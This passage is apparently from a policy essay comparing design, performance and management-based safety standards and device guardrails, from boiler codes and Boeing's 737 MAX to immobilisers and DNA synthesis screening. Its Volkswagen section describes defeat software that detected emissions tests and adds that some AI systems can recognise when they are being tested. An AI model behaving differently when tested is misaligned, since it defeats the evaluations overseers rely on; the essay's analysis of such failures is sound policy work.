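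The confusion gave manufacturers a reason to want a common standard. ASME's committee, formed in 1911, included boilermakers, a steel producer, professors and an insurance engineer. The 1914 edition of its code was 114 small pages long. States and cities began to adopt the code, and in 1919 a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce it uniformly. Their slogan, according to the National Board, was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

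By 2000 annual deaths were down to 14, according to Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler Pressure Vessel Accidents Up 24 Percent in 2000*, even though the population had more than tripled since 1905. The code accounts for only part of this decline, because electric motors had also replaced steam engines in most mills, makers had switched from riveted to welded joints, and reliable automatic flame controls had come into use.

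The causes of the remaining accidents are better evidence that the code worked. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* attributes just one of the 14 deaths to faulty design or fabrication, though the causes of six others were unknown or still under investigation. Operator error and poor maintenance were the leading causes of accidents, as they had been for years, along with low water. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) concluded that boilers needed better-trained operators. As a design standard, the code had dealt with most of the risks that the maker controls but not those that depend on the operator.

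### Leveson's comparison with software

In an article from the early 1990s, Leveson warned that software engineering was at the stage boilermaking had reached around 1830. Hardware had advanced quickly, as steam engines had, while engineers knew little about why programs fail. She compared two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors in an emergency. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, which its builders could check in several ways. The British one had 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, and was too complex for the best checking methods of the time.

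She worried that standards would require methods nobody had shown to work. In one popular method, separate teams write several versions of a program, and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts wear out at random. If each of three versions failed once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others, two would fail together only about 3 times in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If all three versions failed on the same inputs, the majority would still be wrong once in 1,000 uses. A standard that required three versions would look as precise as the formula for a tank wall, but it would rely on the false assumption that the versions fail independently.

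Leveson also objected that badly written standards fall behind the technology and let makers feel that they owe nothing beyond the text, and that companies with a product to sell may dominate the drafting. Standards can also be stricter than necessary, as British rules on electrical insulation were in the 1890s. Those rules helped to delay electrification, although many British engineers thought they prevented fires and injuries. Leveson preferred standards that set general criteria for an acceptable method and relied on competent engineers to choose one.

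The steamboat record suggests that regulators don't always need to wait for a full theory. Scientists did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1852, but Langlois and colleagues think the 1852 law worked largely because of its water-pressure test, which exposed weak boilers without anyone having to know why they were weak.

### Volkswagen and the performance standard

A performance test protects people only if products behave in use as they did in the test. American diesel cars had to emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. Technicians measured emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds with the car's driven wheels on rollers.

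Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. It used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, which saved fuel in some models and exhaust-cleaning fluid in others.

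In 2013, a West Virginia University team funded by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on real roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, or roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed laboratory tests in California. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the same kinds of road, so the limit was achievable.

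Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to correct them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Many other diesel cars in Europe polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, often because their makers had tuned them to a gentle and predictable test. Some of this was legal, so the standard was as much at fault as the makers. From 2017 the European Union added tests on ordinary roads, where traffic, hills and weather vary. These tests at first allowed new diesel models up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but they are much harder to recognise or tune for. Some AI systems can now also recognise when they are being tested.

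A test can also mislead when nobody cheats. The American air bags that injured small women and children had passed crash tests with dummies the size of an average man. Regulators later added smaller dummies to the test.

### When the documents are complete and the hazard remains

In the late 1990s American regulators introduced a management-based system for meat, poultry and fish. A firm had to draw a flow chart of its process, identify the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, and record whether it kept to the limit. The records were meant to let inspectors check work they hadn't seen.

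The FDA could visit fish processors only about once a year, and examined a single product line each time. In about half the visits that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. These inspections were unlikely to catch a firm that falsified its records. A plan that looked honest could also omit a hazard that was expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the expertise a firm uses to find a hidden hazard also helps it conceal that hazard.

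Inspecting plants more often did not fix flawed safety plans. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in meat and poultry plants every working day, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. These plants were less than 1% of those the department inspected and may not have been typical, but they show how a plant could follow its plan fully while its meat carried bacteria that the plan never mentioned.

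Private auditors can add expertise and staff, but the firm they audit usually pays them. An auditor hired by the Peanut Corporation of America rated its Georgia plant "superior" in 2008. Within months, the company's products were causing a nationwide salmonella outbreak, in which more than 700 people fell ill and nine died. Investigators found that the company had shipped peanut products after tests detected salmonella, and had sent customers false laboratory certificates. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay face a similar pressure to please the client.

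Management-based standards may still reduce harm. After the meat rules took effect, the department found salmonella in 10 to 60 per cent fewer samples, depending on the product. Illness from the seven bacteria that health officials tracked fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. These declines are encouraging, but there was no comparison group to show how much of them the rules caused.

Other evidence is weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the safety rule for chemical plants dates only from 1992. Massachusetts requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, though not to carry out the plan, and use of those chemicals fell by 41 per cent in the 1990s. Toxic emissions there fell faster than the national average, but so did emissions in much of the rest of New England, where states had no comparable law.

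### Boeing and delegated certification

Much of the safety standard for aircraft works like a management-based one, although the rules look like performance standards. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which engineers interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that, since one aircraft would have to fly for over 100,000 years. The maker instead lists the possible failures, rates how serious each would be, and calculates how likely it is, so the standard depends on the quality of the maker's analysis.

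The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act for the agency, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing most of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules.

The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification did not know about the change.

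Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic", which allowed the software to depend on one sensor. The analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A US House investigation later found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this and had not told the agency. Boeing also got permission to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

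The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered its flight-control software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had produced a safety analysis for the certification, but it rested on a false assumption about pilots, and the people best placed to correct that assumption worked for Boeing.

The FAA needed the will to act as well as more independent knowledge. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

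There is a serious case for delegation. The engineers who design an aircraft usually know it best, and flying became far safer over the decades in which the FAA and its predecessors relied on delegation. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more say over which of their employees may act for it. The reform will help only if the agency has enough people who can recognise a bad assumption.

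### What each kind needs

A design standard needs settled engineering knowledge. By 1914 ASME's committee could draw on a century of experience with burst boilers and a working theory of why they burst. Even settled knowledge needs updating. By 2001 the code had grown to more than 16,000 pages, and over 800 volunteers were working on it. If a technology changes every few months, engineers may abandon a method while a committee is still debating it.

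A performance standard needs a test that represents real use, including careless use, and that the product cannot detect. Regulators can check the test by measuring products after sale, as the West Virginia team did with three cars and portable instruments. This works for exhaust gases, which a car emits on every trip, but works badly for rare disasters, because there may be no clear measurement until one happens.

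A management-based standard needs an honest organisation and an inspector who knows the technology well enough to notice what the plan leaves out and is free to report it. Having firms pay their own inspectors weakened the steamboat law of 1838, and the same arrangement failed to protect the Peanut Corporation's customers 170 years later.

These needs affect how much of Weinberg's argument for technical solutions applies to standards. A rule on boiler wall thickness comes close to his ideal of a single decision with a visible result. A management-based standard requires many employees to do careful work every day, and it is hard to tell whether it is working until an accident shows that it isn't. Although it is a technical standard, it has most of the weaknesses of training and supervision.

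## Guardrails in devices, and people who resist or defeat them

A guardrail built into a device avoids much of that daily work because it works whether or not anyone remembers the rule. But users who find it a nuisance may remove it, and criminals may try to bypass it.

### Four ways a guardrail can act

Some guardrails make a dangerous state physically impossible. Oxygen and nitrous oxide cylinders have holes in different places, and each inlet on an anaesthetic machine has pins that fit only the cylinder for the right gas. Other guardrails, called interlocks, block operation until the user meets a condition. A microwave oven, for example, won't run with its door open.

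A limiter caps a quantity, such as the current through a fuse or the speed of a car. Heavy Duty Trucking's *NYC Expands Speed, Pedestrian Safety Tech Across Fleet* (2026) reports that New York City has piloted speed limiters and is now putting them in the vehicles it buys and refits. The city can do this without persuading the public because it owns the vehicles and employs the drivers.

Finally, a detector works out what somebody is trying to do and refuses certain uses. Many photocopiers will not copy banknotes.

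| How it acts | Example | Who can remove it | What happens when it fails | How often it blocks legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the danger impossible | Gas fittings for anaesthesia | The hospital's technicians | A damaged fitting may accept the wrong gas | Almost never |
| Blocks operation until the user meets a condition | Seat belt interlock | The owner or a mechanic | The car won't start, or starts when it shouldn't | Often, if the sensors are crude |
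| Limits a quantity | Speed limiter | The owner or a mechanic, unless a law forbids it | The car goes too fast or too slowly | Whenever a driver has a good reason to go faster |
| Detects and refuses a use | Screening of DNA orders | The supplier that runs it | A dangerous order goes through, or a harmless one doesn't | It depends on how strict the supplier makes it |

Engineers can often choose how a guardrail fails. In the lift brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in the 1850s, the rope's tension holds the brake open, so the brake grips if the rope snaps. Stopping is nearly always safe for a lift, but not always for a car, whose driver may be trying to escape a wildfire.

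Detectors can also misclassify uses. A stricter detector catches more dangerous uses but also refuses more harmless ones. Only a more accurate detector can both miss fewer dangerous uses and refuse fewer harmless ones.

### The seat belt interlock of 1974

The road-safety agency NHTSA tried to raise seat belt use with an interlock. Most cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that a belt counted only if someone fastened it after sitting down. Carmakers could have installed automatic protection instead, but nearly all chose the interlock, which was cheaper.

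The interlock made more people wear belts. The researcher Leon Robertson observed drivers on the road and found that about 59 per cent used a belt in cars with the interlock, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars that had only a light and a buzzer. But less than a year after the device was introduced, about four in ten drivers were getting round it. In March 1974 NHTSA expected belt use to fall as more owners learned how to disable the system.

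Drivers who were willing to wear a belt also had reasons to dislike the interlock. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the passenger seat sensor could mistake a bag of groceries for a person and stop the car from starting. The emergency override sometimes failed too. Carmakers had only about six months' notice, and the National Academies found only one NHTSA-funded study of the system. At least one firm wrote to owners of new cars offering a way to bypass the interlock, and a New Jersey motorist sent the letter to NHTSA in protest.

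The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says Congress received more letters about the interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks and let owners and dealers remove the ones already installed. It also limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. The National Academies reported that thirty years later the agency still could not require better belt reminders, which only alert the driver. Congress did not lift the limit on reminders until 2012.

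The United States eventually got people to wear seat belts mainly through laws governing their behavior, which states began to pass in 1984. About nine in ten people in front seats now wear a belt. NHTSA might have kept the interlock if it had been more reliable and had gone through proper trials before its introduction. But even a perfect interlock would have imposed a small demand on every driver on every trip, mostly for that driver's own protection.

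### A detector for impaired drivers

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. A sober driver must not have to do anything for the technology to work. Engineers have worked on sensors that measure alcohol in the air around the driver or through the skin of a finger, and on cameras that track the driver's eyes.

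This avoids the worst feature of the 1974 interlock if the detector rarely makes mistakes. Suppose drivers make 200 million trips a day and one trip in 1,000 involves a drunk driver. A detector that catches 95 per cent of drunk drivers and wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000 would stop about 190,000 drunk drivers and 200,000 sober ones a day. Slightly more than half of the drivers it stopped would be sober. To reduce that share to about one in ten, the detector would have to wrongly stop only one sober driver in 10,000.

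The case for accepting some mistakes is stronger than in 1974, because drunk drivers kill other people as well as themselves. Limiting the car's speed would also do less harm to a sober driver than preventing it from starting. Opponents nevertheless call the device a "kill switch", and in November 2023 the House of Representatives voted only 229 to 201 against blocking funding for the requirement. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

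NHTSA has also been slow with less contentious technology. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that in November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet its emergency braking standard. The agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected and that drivers needed to trust it. Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary. After the interlock, NHTSA has some reason to test first, but people die in preventable crashes while it waits.

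### What the Therac-25 lost

Manufacturers may also remove a guardrail that seems redundant. The Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, could aim a weak electron beam directly at the patient, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. If the strong beam fired while the target was out of place, the patient received a massive overdose.

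The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits that stopped the beam if its parts were in the wrong position. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these hardware interlocks out of a later model, the Therac-25, and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

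According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the software error involved in two of the deaths was also present in the older Therac-20, but hardware interlocks limited its consequences there. The error mostly blew fuses, and nobody traced the cause until after the accidents. The software therefore had a good safety record partly because of the interlocks, and the maker took that record as a reason to leave the interlocks out of the Therac-25.

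The interlocks' main advantage was that they were independent of the software. A second check inside the same program would have given much less protection, because one bug could defeat both checks, just as a shared mistake can make several versions of a program fail.

The Therac-25's software stopped the machine when it detected a fault, but this happened far too often. On some days operators saw as many as 40 minor faults, with messages that explained almost nothing, and they got used to continuing the treatment. When an interlock regularly stops legitimate work, people can learn to ignore it even when the danger is real.

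Leveson and Turner describe a set of changes that the Therac-25's maker announced in February 1987. One was a circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. It protected patients against many errors that nobody had yet found. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may look independent but still depend on software.

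### Immobilisers and car thieves

Car theft is a harder test of a guardrail because thieves set out to cause harm, which drivers and radiation operators don't usually do. An engine immobiliser is an interlock that lets a car start only when it recognises an electronic code in the key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used this rule to measure the effect on theft in the Netherlands.

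Simply comparing new cars with old ones would be misleading, because a car's risk of theft changes with age and newer cars have other security features too. But carmakers had adopted immobilisers at different times. The device became standard on the Volkswagen Golf in 1995 and on the Ford Escort only in 1998, so a Golf and an Escort built in 1996 were the same age but differed in whether they had one. The study covered 24 models and every recorded theft of them from 1995 to 2008, and estimated the equation

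ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with the device) + year + age + model + year of manufacture + error

The four middle terms remove differences due to the calendar year and the car's age, model and year of manufacture. The remaining difference, β, is the immobiliser's effect.

The estimate of β was −0.72, which the working paper reports as 72 per cent less theft of cars with the device. But some thieves had moved to older cars without it, and theft of those cars was 26 per cent higher. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46 per cent. These figures are differences in logarithms. Converted exactly, they give 51 per cent less theft than for unprotected cars at the time, 30 per cent more theft of older cars, and a net reduction of 37 per cent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40 per cent.

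The net figure compares a car that has the device with an unprotected car before thieves began switching targets. It therefore best describes a country where every car has an immobiliser. If only half the cars have one, and theft of the others rises by 30 per cent, total theft falls by only about 4 per cent. The estimate of displacement is imprecise, but other research found the same pattern. Nick Morgan and three colleagues compared countries that adopted immobilisers at different speeds. According to a summary by the criminal-justice blogger Russell Webster, they found that theft fell little while thieves could still switch to older cars, and fell sharply once most cars had the device.

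Displacement to other crimes seems to have been small. Motorcycle theft in the Netherlands kept falling, and only a minority of car thieves seem to have turned to slower and riskier methods. Professional thieves took about ten years to find a technical way past the device. Until then, it worked about as well on newer cars as on the first cars fitted with it.

The device gave the least protection against the most determined thieves. Theft of small, cheap cars fell by about half, while the estimated fall for executive cars was about 15 per cent and could have been due to chance. Joyriders mostly wanted a car that was easy to steal, but professionals had a buyer to supply. Even so, the device was good value. It cost 50 euros a car, and 34 cars were fitted for each theft prevented, so preventing a theft cost about 1,700 euros. A British estimate put the cost of a vehicle theft to society at about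 6,600 euros.

### Hyundai and Kia in two countries

Canada made immobilisers compulsory in 2007, but the United States never did. Most carmakers put them in their American cars anyway. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* that immobilisers were standard on 92 per cent of other brands' 2011 models but only 17 per cent of Hyundai and Kia models. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, the same models had immobilisers in Canada.

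From 2021, videos on social media showed young people how easy the American cars were to steal. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) reports that thefts of the two brands in Minneapolis and Saint Paul rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022. In Minneapolis alone, police linked cars stolen that year to five homicides and 265 crashes. The weakness had been in the cars for a decade, but thefts surged within months because knowledge of how to exploit it spread much faster than anyone could repair millions of cars.

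The companies began offering a software update in 2023. Claims for theft of the whole car were 64 per cent lower for cars with the update, although owners who got it may also have been more careful. HLDI (2025), a bulletin from the Insurance Institute's data arm, found more vandalism claims for the updated cars, possibly because thieves broke in and then failed to start them. The states alleged that thieves often got past the update. The update may have both prevented many thefts and often failed, since a 64 per cent reduction leaves more than a third of the thefts.

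Under a settlement with 35 attorneys general in December 2025, the companies agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and to offer owners of existing cars a free metal part that protects the ignition. They estimated that the part could cost them more than $500 million. Owners have to book an appointment within a year of receiving notice, so millions of people must now act to get protection that could have come with the car.

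Canada's standard prevented thieves from stealing these models in the same easy way. But the country still had a surge of thefts, which cost insurers more than C$1.5 billion in 2023. Organised gangs carried out much of the theft, taking expensive newer vehicles for export even though these vehicles had immobilisers. The standard was 16 years old by then, and in 2024 the government promised to modernise it.

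### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order DNA from a company by sending it the sequence they want. In 2002 researchers showed they could make poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups then developed screening software that DNA suppliers could choose to use.

The software compares each order with genetic sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags the few that match. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need some of the same sequences, so the supplier combines this guardrail with a control on people. Before filling a flagged order, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that customer's work.

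On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening of DNA synthesis a condition of federal research money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone with federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution.

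The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, and a later president could change it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would write screening into law, and NTI wants a combined version that covers every supplier. Neither had passed by mid-November, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House bill was with the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

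Unlike the carmakers that fought air bags, many DNA manufacturers want a law requiring the safeguard, in this case screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies. Suppliers that screen voluntarily pay for it and compete with suppliers that don't screen, so a rule for everyone would remove their disadvantage.

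Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the November policy as a partial measure. In the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural pandemics too.

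American rules may still have some effect abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate buyers face little extra cost or delay. Meeting these goals would still leave some suppliers without screening, and a determined wrongdoer might look for one, as car thieves looked for older cars. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want outsiders to remain unsure which suppliers would let an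 order through.

Car theft shows why partial coverage might help. A thief who can't tell which cars have a hidden device risks failure with all of them, so the device also protects cars without it. But partial coverage is much less reassuring for DNA, because a single engineered pathogen could kill a very large number of people, whereas a country can tolerate some displaced car thefts.

### The freedom to disobey

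Some critics object to guardrails even when they work. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the design of a thing can settle a political question without anyone debating it. He described low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches, which kept out buses and therefore many poor and Black New Yorkers. He believed the planner Robert Moses had intended this. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the rules already banned buses from those roads. But Winner's general argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, since a flight of steps excludes people in wheelchairs even if the architect never thought about them.

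The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a related argument about software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). A law usually threatens a penalty after the act, so people can still break it and defend themselves in court, whereas code can prevent the act. American copyright law, for example, lets a critic copy part of a work to comment on it, but copy protection may block the critic as well as the pirate. The company that writes the code can take away a right that the legislature chose to protect.

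Roger Brownsword, another legal scholar, calls this kind of control "technological management". He imagines a golf club whose members drive their carts where they shouldn't. The club first appeals to their consideration for others, then installs cameras, and finally buys carts that stop when they leave the permitted area. The grass is now safe, but members no longer have to think about why they should protect it. Brownsword worries that a society that used such controls everywhere would lose the habit of acting on moral reasons.

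When a device enforces a rule, people also lose the chance to show that the rule is unjust by breaking it. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Her arrest set off a boycott, and a related court case ended segregation on the city's buses. A bus that physically enforced the seating rule would have made her protest impossible. Guardrails can also leave no room for exceptions. A court may excuse a drunk driver who was fleeing an attacker, but a car built not to start for drunk drivers would not start even in that emergency.

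The usual reply is that the alternatives restrict freedom too. American police arrest hundreds of thousands of people for drunk driving every year, and some of them lose their licences or jobs, or go to jail. To enforce the law, police also have to watch and stop many people who have done nothing wrong, and they don't always choose whom to stop fairly. Van Ours and Vollaard note that immobilisers reduced theft without "a single social worker, police officer or corrections officer". A teenager who can't start a car is also better off than one who steals it and goes to prison.

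This reply is convincing for immobilisers, because the owner keeps full use of the car and a thief has no right to it. It is weaker when a guardrail restricts the owner, who may have a good reason to do what it prevents. An override, such as the brief burst of extra speed that Virginia's limiters allow, helps but reduces the protection. Guardrails also do not always replace surveillance. Virginia's limiters log the driver's trips, and DNA suppliers must keep records of their customers and report suspicious orders. Brownsword himself accepts that technological management may be justified where it protects the conditions on which all human life depends.

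The seat belt interlock also shows that people can contest a built-in rule. Millions of drivers encountered it every morning, knew whom to blame, and got Congress to abolish it within about a year. A guardrail that most people never notice may be easier to keep, but the people it wrongly blocks will find it harder to get it changed.

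## What comparisons of the two approaches have found

The seat belt interlock failed and the immobiliser worked, but single cases can't show which approach usually reduces harm more. That takes evaluations of many measures of both kinds, and researchers have done a large number of these in workplaces.

### The Campbell review of workplace safety

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) compared the main approaches in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They searched for studies up to July 2015, found 60,666 records and kept 100 studies, which evaluated 120 safety measures. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared a treated group with another group before and after the change, and 54 tracked injuries over time. The reviewers rated about a third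 of the evaluations as high quality, a quarter as moderate and the rest as low.

Research comparing ways to prevent workplace injuries has concluded that engineering controls, which remove a hazard or separate workers from it, reduce injuries more than other approaches do. Training and coaching did little on their own. Laws and inspections had small effects, though a small effect across millions of workers can prevent many injuries.

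The review reports most results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference. When injuries are rare, a ratio of 0.28 means about 72 per cent fewer of them.

| Measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to a year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | Strong |
| Teaching to raise awareness | Up to a year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Limited |
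| Training in a skill | One to three years | Not pooled; moderate effect | Limited |
| Legislation | Over three years | Not pooled; little to moderate effect | Limited |
| Enforcement | Up to a year | 0.86 (0.77–0.95) | Limited |
| Enforcement | Over three years | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) | Strong |

The review gives 0.77 for long-term enforcement in one passage and 0.96 in its summary table. Its conclusion that the effect is small fits the 0.96.

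The figure of 0.28 for engineering controls pools only two studies, one of safer hospital containers for used needles and one of a safer knife for opening boxes. A randomised trial of safer injection needles found a smaller reduction (odds ratio 0.72) that could have been due to chance.

The measured effect of the needle containers also depends on which injuries researchers count. The containers reduced injuries from the containers themselves by about 82 per cent, but all injuries from needles and other sharp objects by only about 15 per cent. The pooled figure uses the first result. With the second, it would be about 0.84, roughly the same as for a year of enforcement. Counting only container injuries is the better way to test whether the device works, although the wider count better measures how much of the problem it removes. Training programmes often aim to prevent every kind of injury,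 so researchers judge them by the wider count, which makes engineering look better by comparison.

### Comparisons within one trade

Comparisons within a single trade avoid some of this difficulty. In West Virginia, some logging companies replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines whose operators sit in a cab, and their odds of injury fell by 73 per cent compared with the rest of the industry. Another programme in the state gave company representatives eight hours of training and had inspectors visit logging sites. Its odds ratio was 1.00, but the interval of 0.44 to 2.27 was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Nobody assigned the machines at random, and companies that could afford them may also have been better run.

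Hospital studies suggest that safer devices prevent fewer injuries when workers can decline to use them. One study found 51 per cent fewer needle injuries after managers trained the staff to use safer needles and took the old ones away. In a Texas hospital that introduced safer syringes but left the old ones available, injuries fell by 22 per cent. Mobile lifts for moving patients did little for staff in one medical centre, where few people used them.

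Across the whole review, the advantage of passive controls is less consistent. Their pooled odds ratio was 0.31 in studies with a comparison group. In studies that tracked injuries over time, it was 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. The last two figures are practically the same, although Dyreborg and colleagues read the results as favouring passive controls.

Legislation can work through either approach, so treating it as a single category hides differences in what laws require people to do. An American law that made hospitals use safer needles reduced needle injuries by about a third, while a rule that required training for surface mine workers had no convincing effect.

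A control on people can also work very well if managers enforce it strictly. A Norwegian metalworking company required eye protection and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and were still low ten years later. The study had no comparison group, but the fall was large and lasting enough to take seriously. The company could watch its workers all day and dismiss them, which few governments can do to the people they regulate.

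### A more cautious review of the evidence

For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), the research institute RAND Europe looked at reviews published since 2015. It began with 4,304 records and kept 53 reviews. Most of the reviews that assessed the quality of their studies found it poor or moderate. Researchers had often measured what workers knew or believed about safety instead of counting injuries. In one review of safety training, only three of 90 evaluations measured accidents or injuries.

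The two reviews agree that much of the evidence is weak, that legislation can reduce injuries, and that combining several measures sometimes works. However, Lloyd's Register Foundation does not rank engineering above training, and concludes that nobody can yet say what works across industries. The two reviews' findings are not fully independent, because the Campbell review is one of the 53 that Lloyd's Register Foundation covers.

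Engineering controls are therefore well supported for particular hazards with a known physical cause, such as an exposed needle, but the evidence that they work better than training everywhere is much weaker.

### Tractors in Sweden

Farming allows a more direct comparison, because Sweden changed its tractors while researchers elsewhere ran randomised trials of safety education. An overturning tractor can crush its driver, but a strong frame or cab leaves a space in which the driver can survive.

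Sweden required such protection on all new tractors from July 1959. In 1965 it extended the requirement to older tractors that employees drove. It required full cabs on new tractors in 1970 and on all tractors by 1981. Farmers resisted and received no money towards the cost, but the labour inspectorate enforced the rules.

*Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998) compared rollover deaths with the number of tractors in use. In 1957–1964, rollovers killed about 23 people a year, or 12 per 100,000 tractors. In 1984–1990, they killed about one person every two and a half years, or 0.2 per 100,000 tractors a year. The death rate fell by about 98 per cent, while the share of tractors with rollover protection rose from 6 to 93 per cent.

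Some of this fall had other causes. The earlier figures include forestry, which the later ones leave out. Newer tractors had a lower centre of gravity, so they tipped over less easily, and farmers may have become better at avoiding dangerous ground. Many of the additional tractors were spares that farmers seldom drove, which lowers deaths per tractor. But deaths per hour of driving fell just as steeply, from an estimated 25 to 0.3 per 100 million hours.

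The pattern of injuries also suggests that the frames and cabs made rollovers less deadly. At first, more than half of the recorded rollover injuries were fatal, but by the late 1980s fewer than one in ten were. If farmers had only been having fewer rollovers, fatal and non-fatal injuries should have fallen by similar proportions. The CDC, the American public-health agency, also judged that the rules had probably contributed substantially to the decline.

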